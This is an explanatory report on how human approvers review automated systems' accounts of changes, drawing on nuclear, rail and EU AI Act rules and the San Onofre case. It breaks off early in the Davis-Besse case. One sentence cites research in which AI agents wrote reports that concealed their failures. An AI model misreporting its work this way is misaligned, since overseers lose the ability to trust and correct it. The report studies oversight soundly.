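# Human Review of Automated Systems' Claims Before Changes Are Authorised

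## What a reviewer is asked to check

Review before authorisation means holding back a change until a person has approved it. Nuclear plants, railways, aircraft makers, hospitals and AI developers all rely on it, often with two approvers. Approvers rarely inspect the whole change. They usually read an account of it, such as a test report, a safety analysis or a screen of readings, and computers now calculate or write a growing share of those accounts. The practice protects people only if approvers catch errors in what they read, including omissions.

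Suppose a chemical plant has a pump that cools a storage tank. An automated system rewrites the pump's control software so that the pump reaches full speed in four seconds instead of twelve. The system runs its tests and reports in a one-page summary that the new software passed all 40 and that the change is safe. An engineer must approve the software before the plant can install it, and she has only the summary to base her decision on.

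That page is her evidence package, meaning the documents, displays or statements that an approver has in front of her. The source record is the original data, log, drawing, equipment or text that a person or a machine used to make the summary. Here it is the test log, the code and the pump itself.

### Truth, completeness and acceptability

The engineer must judge whether the statements on the page are true, whether anything relevant is missing from it, and whether the change is acceptable given the facts.

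A reviewer is first asked to check whether the claims in the evidence package are true. If the package includes the claim that all 40 tests passed, but the log shows 38 passes and two failures, that claim is false. The reviewer may well miss this, but she knows from the claim what to look up, and she will find the error if she opens the log and counts.

Now suppose that all 40 tests did pass, but the system ran them all on mains power. A fast start on the backup generator draws too much current and trips a breaker, so the pump will not start in a power cut. The summary does not mention the generator. This is an omission, a relevant fact missing from the evidence package. The engineer can compare the test count with the log and find no discrepancy. The only false word in the summary is "safe", a conclusion she cannot look up in a log.

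The philosopher Guido Melchior argues in *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (2022) that a person cannot check a claim by a method that would indicate the claim was true even if it were false. By this standard, a reviewer can check a total by counting passes in the log, because the count would reveal an error. But a reviewer cannot check whether a page is complete just by reading it. A page about a pump with no generator problem can be word for word the same as a page that leaves the problem out, so a reader who has only the page will reach the same verdict on both.

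To check for an omission, the reviewer needs something from outside the page, such as a list of conditions that every pump test must cover or her own memory of a breaker that tripped last year. A form with a box marked "backup power" would also work, because the empty box would show the omission. These aids work only for facts that somebody thought of beforehand. Reading the entire source record is more thorough but takes far more work, because she can check a statement against one log entry but has to read every entry to check that nothing was left out. In this case, even the full log would not show her what is missing, because nobody ran the generator test and so it has no entry.

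The system that made and tested the change also wrote the page describing it. This matters because, as Melchior holds, checking a source's reliability requires information from a second, independent source. The requirement has some practical importance for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite work in which such agents produced reports that concealed their failures.

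The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires the information a plant operator gives the regulator to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Completeness is a separate duty from accuracy, so an operator can break the rule by leaving out a material fact, even if every sentence is true. Somebody also has to decide which facts are material, and the person who writes the summary usually does this before the approver sees anything.

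Acceptability is a separate question. An engineer who knows about the generator might still accept the software, because the plant may have a second pump or the fast start may prevent a more common problem than power cuts. Two engineers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to install the software, and testing can't settle that disagreement. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI in software security, points out that a test can only compare a product with a stated requirement. If nobody wrote down that the pump must start on backup power, the software can pass every test and still be wrong. Ghanem leaves that kind of error to the person who owns the requirement.

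### Four arrangements that people confuse

Several arrangements bring a second person into a piece of work, and they guard against different things.

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to take part in an act so that neither can do it alone. It is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised acts. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* deals only with access, and allows no lone individual unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) also requires each member of the pair to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act promptly, and to take immediate steps to stop it. A violation occurs as soon as one person alone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person never touches it. The second person watches the act itself rather than relying on a summary of it.

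In independent verification, a second person establishes the state of something without relying on the first person's result. This catches slips, such as a technician closing the wrong valve. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a review of human checking in high-hazard industries, quotes an American handbook that requires time and distance between the verifier and the original action. At the pump, a second technician would walk to the breaker and read its setting without having seen the first technician's note.

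A primed check is a second check by someone who already knows the first person's answer. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a guide to the vocabulary by the human factors consultancy Human Reliability, gives the example of a nurse who asks a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds 5 mg of morphine. The colleague already knows the answer, so she will tend to see what she expects to see. The nursing review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes the remedy, in which the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order and looks at her colleague's verification only after finishing her own.

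Primed checks are meant to catch the same slips as independent verification, but they often persist for another reason. The hospital ethnography *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* traces them to a rule that two nurses must sign for a medicine. When staff and time were short, a primed check was the practical way to get the second signature. The engineer with her one-page summary is in much the same position as the second nurse, because she has read the word "safe" before looking at anything else.

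An approval gate is a point at which a change cannot proceed until a named person authorises it. It is meant to stop bad decisions, and it is the only one of these arrangements that requires someone to decide whether the change is acceptable. Two people can carry out a bad plan while fully complying with the two-person rule, and an independent verifier can confirm that every valve is in the position that plan specifies.

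In practice the arrangements overlap. If a gate requires two signatures, but the second signer reads the first signer's conclusion and agrees with it, the plant has a primed check rather than fully independent verification. This problem is usually called dependence, the degree to which one checker's failure makes the next checker's failure more likely. Watson and Sides note that, because of dependence, one person working alone sometimes does better than two.

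Watson and Sides also complain that industries use these words inconsistently. Human Reliability, for example, lists "independent verification" as another name for a check by one person with nobody else involved. Watson and Sides further distinguish checks that prevent an error from checks that reveal one, a distinction that workplaces often blur. A check that reveals an error helps only if there is still time to correct it, which is a reason to put the gate before the change takes effect.

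### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag.

The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition of these mistakes: a person who follows wrong advice makes a "commission error", and a person who misses an unflagged problem makes an "omission error". The second term can be confusing here because it describes a failure by the reader, whereas an omission in an evidence package is a defect in the document, whether or not anybody notices it. The two often occur together, as when the summary leaves out the generator and the engineer then fails to think of it.

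The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

### What makes a review meaningful

Legislators and researchers often say that human review must be "meaningful" or "effective", as opposed to a person signing whatever arrives. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the two words as synonyms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) finds the same contrast in European law. The data protection regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and an employer might comply on paper by having someone approve them without checking, while the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

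Human review meets a workable standard if the reviewer can detect errors in the system's claims, has the time and authority to refuse the change, and sometimes does refuse it for the right reason.

Detecting errors takes evidence and skill. Sterz and colleagues ask for "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, to see the risk and know what would reduce it. Ghanem sets a harder test, that the reviewer could do the task unaided. Access to the evidence is not enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people have followed wrong advice even with enough information in front of them to see that it was wrong.

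It is easier to judge whether a reviewer has enough time. If a competent engineer needs two hours to review the pump's test log but has only ten minutes, her approval adds little. Ghanem would not keep the approval step in such cases. He proposes instead that people set limits in advance on what the machine may do, keep its actions reversible, and audit a sample afterwards.

Reviewers also need real authority to refuse a change. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats approval as largely formal when the reviewer cannot change the outcome. Reviewers who have the power to refuse may still be reluctant to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore includes willingness among its conditions and lists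 the cost of delay as one of the things that make intervention hard. For example, an engineer whose refusal would stop production for a week is under pressure to approve the change, even if no procedure mentions it.

Most of these conditions describe what a reviewer is able to do. They come from argument and earlier research; neither Sterz and colleagues nor Ghanem ran an experiment to test their lists. The requirement that a reviewer sometimes refuse instead concerns what she actually does. Ghanem says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Melchior's theory implies the same, because approval from a reviewer who would approve anything gives no information about whether the change is good or bad.

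However, if no bad change has ever reached the engineer, a perfect reviewer would also have approved everything. We need to know what she would have done with a bad change, and one way to find out is to send her a seeded fault, which is an error planted deliberately to measure or maintain a reviewer's performance. Her reasons for refusing a change matter too, since a reviewer who refused a tenth of changes at random would detect nothing.

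### Why the approval rate is not enough

Suppose two engineers each review the same 1,000 changes, of which 50 are unsafe. One refuses exactly those 50, while the other refuses 50 safe changes and approves all the unsafe ones. Both have an approval rate of 95 per cent.

The careful engineer and her colleague differ in their unsafe approval rate, the share of changes a reviewer approved but should have refused. She approved none of the 50 unsafe changes and her colleague approved all of them, so their rates are zero and 100 per cent. As a share of all 1,000 changes, the colleague's rate is only 5 per cent, which sounds tolerable, so the denominator is worth checking whenever such a figure appears.

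The unsafe approval rate is not a sufficient measure on its own, because an engineer who refused every change would score zero but no repairs would be approved. Some of the refused changes would have improved safety. Research on automation has long recognised both failures, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard terms: "misuse" for relying on a machine too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little, often after false alarms. A warning that makes reviewers refuse more changes of every kind will reduce unsafe approvals without improving their ability to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. Detecting this requires counting both unsafe approvals and wrongly refused safe changes.

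### Where the evidence comes from

Counting either kind of mistake requires knowing which changes were unsafe, and the available kinds of evidence differ mostly in how well they show this.

Rules and standards specify what an approver should see and do, but not how often the review works. Accident investigations reconstruct, sometimes hour by hour, what information an approver had and what was missing, and they are the best source on how omissions arise in real organisations. But investigators study failures, so their reports cannot show how often reviews fail, and they already know the outcome when they judge what was relevant. Theory can show what follows if two checkers tend to miss the same things, but not how strong that tendency is in real checkers.

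Experiments come closest to measuring detection, because the experimenter plants the error and can count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. They are less realistic, though, since a volunteer will not have to rely on the pump. Workplace records cover real reviewers with real workloads, and they can show how long people spend and how often they refuse, but usually nobody goes back to check whether an approval was correct. If the engineer approves the new software and the mains supply never fails, the plant's records will show a sound decision even if the approval was wrong.

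## What the rules in nuclear power, rail and other industries put before the approver

Anyone designing a review must decide who approves, what the approver sees, whether she can reach the source record, and what she signs for. Industries differ widely on these points. In nuclear weapons work, the second person stands beside the first and watches, while the approver of a reactor change may do the whole review from her desk. Rail uses both methods, and European AI law leaves much of the choice to the company that builds the system.

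### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in May 2021, requires at least two authorised people to be present at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must be able to recognise a wrong act, as the Air Force's rules also require, and must understand the task's safety and security requirements. A guard who watches a technician open a panel without knowing which panel she should open does not satisfy the rule.

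The U.S. Air Force also restricts who may form a pair. Each member needs certification under a personnel reliability programme, training in nuclear safety and security, and an assignment to the task. Two people with only interim certification cannot pair up, and the person who controls entry to the area cannot pair with somebody inside it. A specialist who does not qualify may come in for a specific job, but only if a full team escorts them. The wording is softer for the escorts, who "should" be capable of detecting a wrong act, presumably because the specialist may well know more about the job than either of them.

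The two-person rule is aimed at malice as well as mistakes. The current parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 secrets from joining a two-person team that could get near a weapon. Those secrets cover how someone might deliberately set off an unauthorised nuclear explosion. The policy defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without implying absolute assurance against it.

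Both people watch the act, so they hardly need access to a source record, and a signature afterwards would add little. Seals provide a lasting trace. Only two-person teams may install them and verify that they remain intact, and the people who store certain seals must not install them.

The manual has another procedure that relies on direct inspection. The military tests its weapons with dummies that look like real warheads and can contain real arming and firing parts. Before such a test, staff must establish that no actual warhead is inside. They examine tamper-evident seals and serial numbers, look for physical or electrical differences that engineers built into the dummies, and measure radiation. The radiation reading would be the same even if a wrong label misled someone who read only the paperwork. The manual requires staff to combine these methods and to verify at the last practical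 opportunity before an operational test.

For a change to the equipment around a weapon, the manager of the weapon programme submits design and test data. An independent technical reviewer analyses it and makes a recommendation, and the military department then certifies the equipment or returns the submission. So even in this field, design approval depends largely on documents, although the handling of weapons is observed directly.

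### Valves and switches after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power plants rely on a different check for routine work, called independent verification. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, valves in the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply of cooling water, were in the wrong position when the plant needed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) calls this perhaps the most notorious case of a staff error making an event worse. In November 1980 the commission published its plan of improvements after the accident, NUREG-0737, which required plants to review their procedures and add independent verification where it was missing. The requirement applied when staff took equipment out of service for maintenance, testing or calibration, and when they put it back.

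Suppose a technician closes the valves on either side of a pump to isolate it for repair, and hangs tags on them so that nobody opens them by mistake. After the repair, she removes the tags and reopens the valves. A second qualified operator then checks that every valve and switch is in the position the procedure specifies. Both initial or sign, the technician for setting the positions and the operator for verifying them.

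A plant can skip the second check of positions if a safe functional test will prove that all the equipment involved is correctly aligned. The commission warned plants to look closely at what such a test covers. Operators often test a pump on recirculation, which sends water round a loop instead of out to the system the pump serves, so the test may succeed even when a valve further down the line to that system is shut. The 40 tests on mains power in the earlier example had the same weakness.

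One of the two verifications can be made from the control room if an operator directly observes and documents a "positive" indication there. The notice doesn't define "positive", but it most naturally means a lamp that responds to the valve's actual position rather than to the command sent to it. An operator who relies on the lamp is still checking an indication of the valve's position rather than the valve itself.

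For most work, DOE (1993), a Department of Energy standard, recommends the usual separation by time and distance, so that the verifier is not influenced by having watched the original action. The weapons rule is nearly the opposite, since it requires the second person to watch. The difference makes sense because someone who watches can stop a bad act, but may come to share the first person's mistaken view of it. Checking later reduces that risk, but the verifier can then only find what has already gone wrong.

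Some actions cause damage immediately, so checking them afterwards is no use. The nuclear industry uses concurrent verification for these actions. Watson and Sides describe this as two people at the same place and time separately confirming the condition of a component before, during and after the action. This makes the checks somewhat less independent but gives the two people a chance to prevent the error.

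Under the DOE standard, the verifier only checks whether a component's position or a calculation meets set criteria, normally those in an operating procedure or a checklist. She does not move anything herself. By signing, she confirms that a valve matches the checklist, but not that the checklist is correct.

The commission issued its 1984 notice because errors had continued "at an excessive rate" after the new requirement. Its inspectors found weaknesses in how plants defined "independent verification" and "qualified personnel". They also found procedures that did not make clear what a person had to complete before signing. At the Turkey Point plant in Florida in April 1983, an operator was told to check that valves in some new steam lines were shut and to hang tags on them. Valves in the older lines were closed and tagged instead, which disabled two emergency feedwater pumps. The same operator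 noticed the error five days later.

A case at Arkansas Nuclear One is more troubling because the documents contained the facts. Three successive quarterly tests of the station batteries in 1982 and 1983 gave results outside the permitted limits, and nobody corrected the problem. The procedure listed the limits but did not identify them as criteria for accepting or rejecting a result, and it was vague about what the tester should do if a reading fell outside them. Even people with access to the source record could not tell from the form that a reading was a failure.

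### Changing a US reactor under 10 CFR 50.59

Independent verification checks whether equipment is in the position the plant's procedures specify. A change to the plant itself goes through a separate process, governed in the United States by the rule 10 CFR 50.59. A reactor's licence depends partly on its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design, construction and operation. The rule sets out when the operating company may depart from that description without asking the regulator first.

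The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) describes the process's steps, which come from industry guidance that NRC staff accept.

The company's staff first decide whether the rule covers the proposed activity (applicability) and, if so, whether the activity needs a full evaluation (screening). Under the industry guidance, screening depends mainly on whether the change could adversely affect a function that the safety report describes.

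A change that does not pass the screen goes to a written evaluation against eight criteria. Four cover whether, for accidents and malfunctions the safety report already analyses, the change would cause a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two cover whether it could create an accident of a different type or a malfunction with a different result. Another covers the design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. The last is whether the company has departed from a calculation method described in the safety report.

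If the change meets any of the eight criteria, or requires a change to the technical specifications in the licence, the company must apply for a licence amendment and wait while the commission's staff review the proposal and write their own safety evaluation. If neither condition applies, the company can go ahead on its own authority.

Finally, the company has to keep a written evaluation that gives its basis for concluding that no amendment was necessary. It also has to send the commission a report at least every two years, but this contains only a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation.

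Suppose the pump from the earlier example belonged to a reactor and the safety report described its cooling function. A screener who knew only that the new software made the pump start faster might see an improvement, find no adverse effect and stop there. A screener who also knew about the backup generator would see that the pump might not start in a power cut, and would send the change on for evaluation, where it would probably meet the criterion on equipment malfunctions. Both would have followed the process correctly on the facts they had. A fact missing at screening can therefore prevent all later stages, including any review by the regulator.

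This early decision is important because it is made so often. The Inspector General counted about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or some 49,000 in total nationwide. On those figures, about 99 in 100 screenings lead to no evaluation.

Some of the changes exempt from prior approval are large. Steam generators, for example, are large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbines. Of the 65 plants that use them, 53 had replaced theirs under this rule since 1989, and only six had done so after a licence amendment.

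Most outside scrutiny happens afterwards and covers only a sample. The commission inspects each plant's use of the rule every three years. A 2009 inspection at San Onofre in California, whose replacement steam generators later wore out early, covered 35 items. A two-reactor plant working at the average rate would complete nearly 2,900 screenings and evaluations in three years, so 35 items would be roughly one in 80.

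The inspectors can ask for the screening and evaluation package, which is closer to the source record than the company's summary. But one senior manager told the Inspector General that the inspection is meant to determine whether companies apply the rule correctly and reach the right conclusion about the need for approval, not to find design flaws. Similarly, the company approver's signature under this rule means that the change does not need the commission's permission. Other procedures govern whether the design is sound.

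### Railway signalling

Railways combine physical tests of the equipment with a separate review of the safety argument. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's rail infrastructure, sets out the tests for new and altered signalling in its testing handbooks.

The simplest test is the wire count. A tester goes to the relay room or equipment cabinet, counts the wires on each terminal and compares the number with the wiring diagram. If the diagram shows two wires and there are three, something is wrong. The test is tedious and rather crude, but it can reveal an undocumented wire.

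In functional tests, the tester then operates the equipment to check that the signalling behaves as it should, for example that a signal stays red while a train occupies the track ahead. Testers should be independent of the people who designed or installed the signalling works. A tester in charge collates the results and certifies that the signalling is fit for use. That person has access to the equipment as well as the drawings, and the certificate covers the state of the actual installation.

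A wire count is only as reliable as the diagram, and a functional test covers only the conditions in its plan. With temporary wiring, the equipment tested may also differ from the equipment that later goes into service. The collisions at Clapham Junction in 1988 and Waterloo in 2017 both followed signalling work that left unsafe wiring that testing had not detected.

Modern electronic signalling runs on software, which nobody can check by counting wires, so the European standards put more weight on documents and on the separation of roles. The main standards are EN 50126 (2017) on the overall safety process, EN 50129 (2018) on electronic signalling and EN 50716 (2023) on software, which replaces EN 50128. A verifier checks whether the output of each stage of the work meets that stage's requirements, and a validator considers whether the finished system meets the requirements for its intended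 use. For the most safety-critical functions, the designer cannot also be the verifier.

An independent safety assessor then judges whether the system meets its safety requirements. The main document is the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose. Under EN 50129, it contains a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. The assessor can normally ask for the test records and analyses behind the argument, but starts from a document the supplier wrote and organised.

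EU law adds a further reviewer. Regulation 402/2013, the common safety method for risk assessment, applies to technical, operational and organisational changes on the railway. The company proposing a change first decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is "significant". The company considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it. It must also consider recent changes that it judged insignificant one at a time, which should stop it from splitting a large change into harmless-looking pieces.

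If the company decides that the change is not significant, it only has to document its reasons. If the change is significant, the company identifies the hazards and shows that it has controlled the risks by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then examines how the company applied this process and whether the results are suitable. Under the regulation, the body should gain a thorough understanding of the change from the company's documentation.

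The assessment body signs a safety assessment report, and the proposer signs a declaration that all identified hazards and their risks are under acceptable control. The declaration does not cover hazards that nobody thought of.

As under the American reactor rule, the organisation that wants the change makes the first judgement about whether an outsider needs to review it beforehand. This is probably unavoidable when plants and railways make so many changes, but it means that the reviewer's independence is a safeguard only for the changes that are sent to her.

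### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Such oversight is much less established in these fields than in nuclear power or rail.

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to July 2026) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. In general, the article does not require a person to approve each output.

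The list does not include access to the source record. A recruiter who oversees a hiring system might receive a score for each applicant, an explanation of the score and a button to override it. Whether she must also be able to read the application itself depends on how one interprets "effectively overseen" and "duly monitor". This is vaguer than requiring a wire count, but the article covers everything from exam marking to medical devices, and a detailed rule about evidence would be hard to write for all of them.

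The Act comes much closer to an approval gate in one case, remote biometric identification, where systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

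The word "separately" suggests independent verification, but the Act requires less than the nuclear standard does. Its recital 73, an explanatory passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The article does not require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second. Both people also know the machine's answer before they start, because that is what they have to confirm. By the definitions used in nursing or nuclear work, the process could easily become two primed checks.

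The article also doesn't specify what the two people look at. They could compare the original camera image with the database photograph, which would give them the source record or something near it. Or they could look at a name and a confidence score, which would give them only the system's account. The Act's separate record-keeping rules do at least require the system's logs to identify the people who verified a result.

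The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption is large, because agencies in these fields are among the most obvious users of the technology, and a wrong match can lead to somebody losing their liberty.

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply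 by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. Until there is a standard for oversight, providers have to work out for themselves what Article 14 requires.

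*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers how authorities might test compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. What a certificate would mean depends on the test used. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and a training course, but only a test with seeded faults would show whether overseers notice a wrong output.

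### The thing, a record or an argument

The table sorts the regimes by what the approver mainly inspects. Omissions are most dangerous towards the bottom, where the approver relies mostly on an argument, because nothing in an otherwise sound argument shows that a hazard is missing. A tester inspecting equipment can count an extra wire even if nobody reported it. But direct inspection suits questions about the equipment's present state. It can't show how a new steam generator's tubes will wear over the next few years, so somebody has to make an argument about that and somebody else has to read it.

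These rules show what the rule-makers intended, not what happens in practice. The two can differ widely even inside a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its project managers 90 days to review each periodic update to a plant's safety report. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the 21 most recent updates in two branches, it found that managers had reviewed five on time and nine after more than a year. There is even less evidence on the checks themselves, and Watson and Sides found none on whether the nuclear industry's verification methods are as reliable as plants expect.

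| Regime | Who checks or approves | What they mainly inspect | What their approval means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling nuclear weapons | Two trained people, together | The thing: the weapon and the act | Nobody acted alone or incorrectly |
| Valve and switch positions | A second qualified operator | The thing, or sometimes an instrument reading | The position matches the procedure |
| British signalling tests | Independent testers and a tester in charge | The thing, compared with drawings | The installation is fit for use |
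| Remote biometric identification in the EU | At least two competent people | A record: the system's match, with or without the original images | The identification is confirmed |
| US reactor changes under 10 CFR 50.59 | The operating company's staff | An argument: the screening and any written evaluation | The change needs no prior approval from the regulator |
| Significant changes to EU railways | The proposer, after an independent assessment | An argument: the risk assessment and its supporting documents | Identified hazards are under acceptable control |

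## Investigations of nuclear approvals

After an approval goes wrong, investigators can sometimes work out what the approver saw and compare it with the source record. The records of two American reactor cases are detailed enough for this comparison, and in both cases the approvers relied on an account with a serious gap. In a third case, military officers received a false warning of a missile attack and discovered the error within minutes because they could check with the people who ran the sensors.

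### San Onofre's steam generators

In 2004 Southern California Edison, which ran the San Onofre plant, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four steam generators to replace the ones wearing out in its two working reactors. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million. Each new generator carried the reactor's hot water through 9,727 thin tubes, 377 more than each old one had. Water and steam flow past the outside of the tubes, and if the flow is too fast for the supports to hold the tubes steady, the tubes shake and wear through.

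Mitsubishi used two computer programs to show that this would not happen. FIT-III calculated the flow's speed, density and steam content. FIVATS used those figures to calculate a stability ratio for each tube, which is the speed of the flow divided by the speed at which the tube would become unstable. The design limit was 1.0.

The speeds were wrong partly because the calculation used the wrong distance between the tubes. *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), an inspection report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the formula from the engineering code that Mitsubishi had adopted. The speed in the gaps equals the speed without tubes multiplied by P/(P − D), where P is the distance between the centres of neighbouring tubes and D is the diameter of a tube. With tubes 0.75 inches across and the correct distance of 1.0 inch, the flow is four times as fast in the gaps.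 The FIT-III results used 1.73 inches, a distance measured in a different direction, which gives a factor of less than 1.8. This error alone would more than halve the calculated speed.

In the curved section at the top of the tubes, the calculated speeds were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the stability ratios were 20 to 40 per cent too low. More accurate figures would have put some of the tubes over the limit.

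Edison's engineers therefore had design documents in which the tubes looked stable. They approved the vibration analysis in January 2008 and the flow analysis in April. The error was a misstatement that a careful reader had some chance of catching. Both documents gave the two distances, 1.0 and 1.73 inches, so an engineer with the code at hand could have asked which one was used to calculate the speeds.

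There was also an omission, which was much harder to find. Designers of steam generators had not considered whether tubes might vibrate in the plane of their bend. Nobody had seen this in an operating steam generator, and designers believed that preventing vibration out of that plane would prevent it too. At San Onofre, in-plane vibration made tubes rub against each other. An engineer who compared the documents with normal industry practice would have found nothing missing, because the whole industry did not consider in-plane vibration.

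Edison's staff repeatedly questioned the FIT-III results, and whether the program was suitable at all, before accepting Mitsubishi's design. Letters, emails and minutes from the project's early years record concerns about the flow's speed, its steam content and the supports, which together determine whether tubes become unstable. Mitsubishi hired consultants with experience of large steam generators but did not rigorously evaluate all their concerns.

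Mitsubishi's answer on the speeds is an example of dependence. It compared them with the speeds in its other steam generators that had a triangular tube pattern, but it had calculated those with FIT-III too. If the program made the same mistake each time, the results would agree and give false reassurance. The NRC found that Mitsubishi had not compared the speeds with those in other steam generators of similar size.

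Edison also had to decide whether it needed the NRC's permission to install the new equipment. Using the 10 CFR 50.59 process described in the previous section, it concluded that it needed permission only to amend some related limits in the licence. Edison identified three changes in calculation methods that needed a full evaluation. It marked the seven criteria on physical changes "N/A" and answered "no" to the one on methods.

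The NRC Office of the Inspector General later compared this package with the plant's safety report. In one section of the safety report, investigators found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison had never listed for screening.

As with the one-page summary of the pump software, nothing in the package showed that these 14 were missing. To find them, a reader would have had to go through the safety report, list everything the new steam generators affected, and compare that list with Edison's.

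One NRC inspector described doing more or less that. His team of three visited the plant in August and September 2009, reviewed the package as one of 35 items, and reported no significant findings. He was on roughly his second inspection of this kind and, by his own account, had come to the work straight from college. He spent two or three days on the package, with some help from the others, and remembered asking Edison's engineers for the calculations behind their statements. He said he searched the safety report for every mention of "steam generator" and compared what he found with what the company had found. But he did not remember looking at the section with the 14 changes. When the investigators showed him several of them, he said he would have expected to see them in the screening.

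Some of the 14 may not have been errors. The NRC's reactor office replied in 2014 that it could not tell from its records whether Edison had replaced the computer programs, and that Edison might have properly screened out some of the changes. The rule does not require companies to document screening, so the question remained unresolved.

On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the Unit 3 steam generators leaked after 11 months in service, and the operators shut the reactor down. The estimated radiation dose to a member of the public was less than a millionth of the annual limit. Edison then tested 129 tubes under pressure, and eight failed. Neither reactor ran again, and in June 2013 Edison announced that both would close permanently.

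NRC managers disagreed about what their review should have achieved. The former director of the reactor office told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the 50.59 process would not have prevented the leak and could not stop a company "from buying bad equipment". Another senior manager said, "They screwed it up and we didn't pick it up." He said an inspection could catch a design flaw, although that was not its purpose.

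The former head of the NRC's regional office thought a full licence review would have helped. The design allowed for up to 95 per cent steam by volume in the flow, and no other plant went above 90, so he was sure a reviewer would have asked why. A later calculation with a different program put the peak at 99.6 per cent.

In 2015 the agency published its own review, which upheld the process. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) argue that a company must establish that a design is sound before it applies the 50.59 test. Edison did not know about the flaw, so its evaluation could not have included it. They call the problems with the package "tangential" to the cause of the leak. They also defend the 2009 inspection on the grounds that inspectors only sample a company's work.

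The review led to 17 actions, including more training for inspectors and a notice to companies on the importance of addressing each applicable change in the safety report. In *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre*, the NRC's summary for the public, Sigmon presents these actions as improvements to tools that already work.

Dapas and colleagues were all senior NRC managers, and Dapas by then ran the regional office whose inspectors had passed the package. Even so, they seem right about the cause. There is no evidence that any of the 14 unlisted changes made the tubes wear, and a complete list would not have corrected the flow speeds. But their argument means Edison's own design check was the main protection against a bad design, and that check failed. We can't know whether a licence review would have done better.

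After the leak, an NRC specialist found that Edison had not properly justified two of the listed changes. In a follow-up inspection report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the NRC concluded that neither change had needed a licence amendment. It reasoned that it had approved the methods for similar uses at other plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General pointed out, however, that the rule requires approval for the "intended" use.

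### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Nobody had recognised the flaw at San Onofre when the NRC inspected the package, but the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had photographs of the problem in its own files.

The reactor there sits in a steel vessel with a lid about six inches thick, known as the vessel head. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat into the steel if it leaks out and stays liquid. In spring 2001 the operator of a plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several of its nozzles, which meant that one might snap off. That August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why it was safe to wait.

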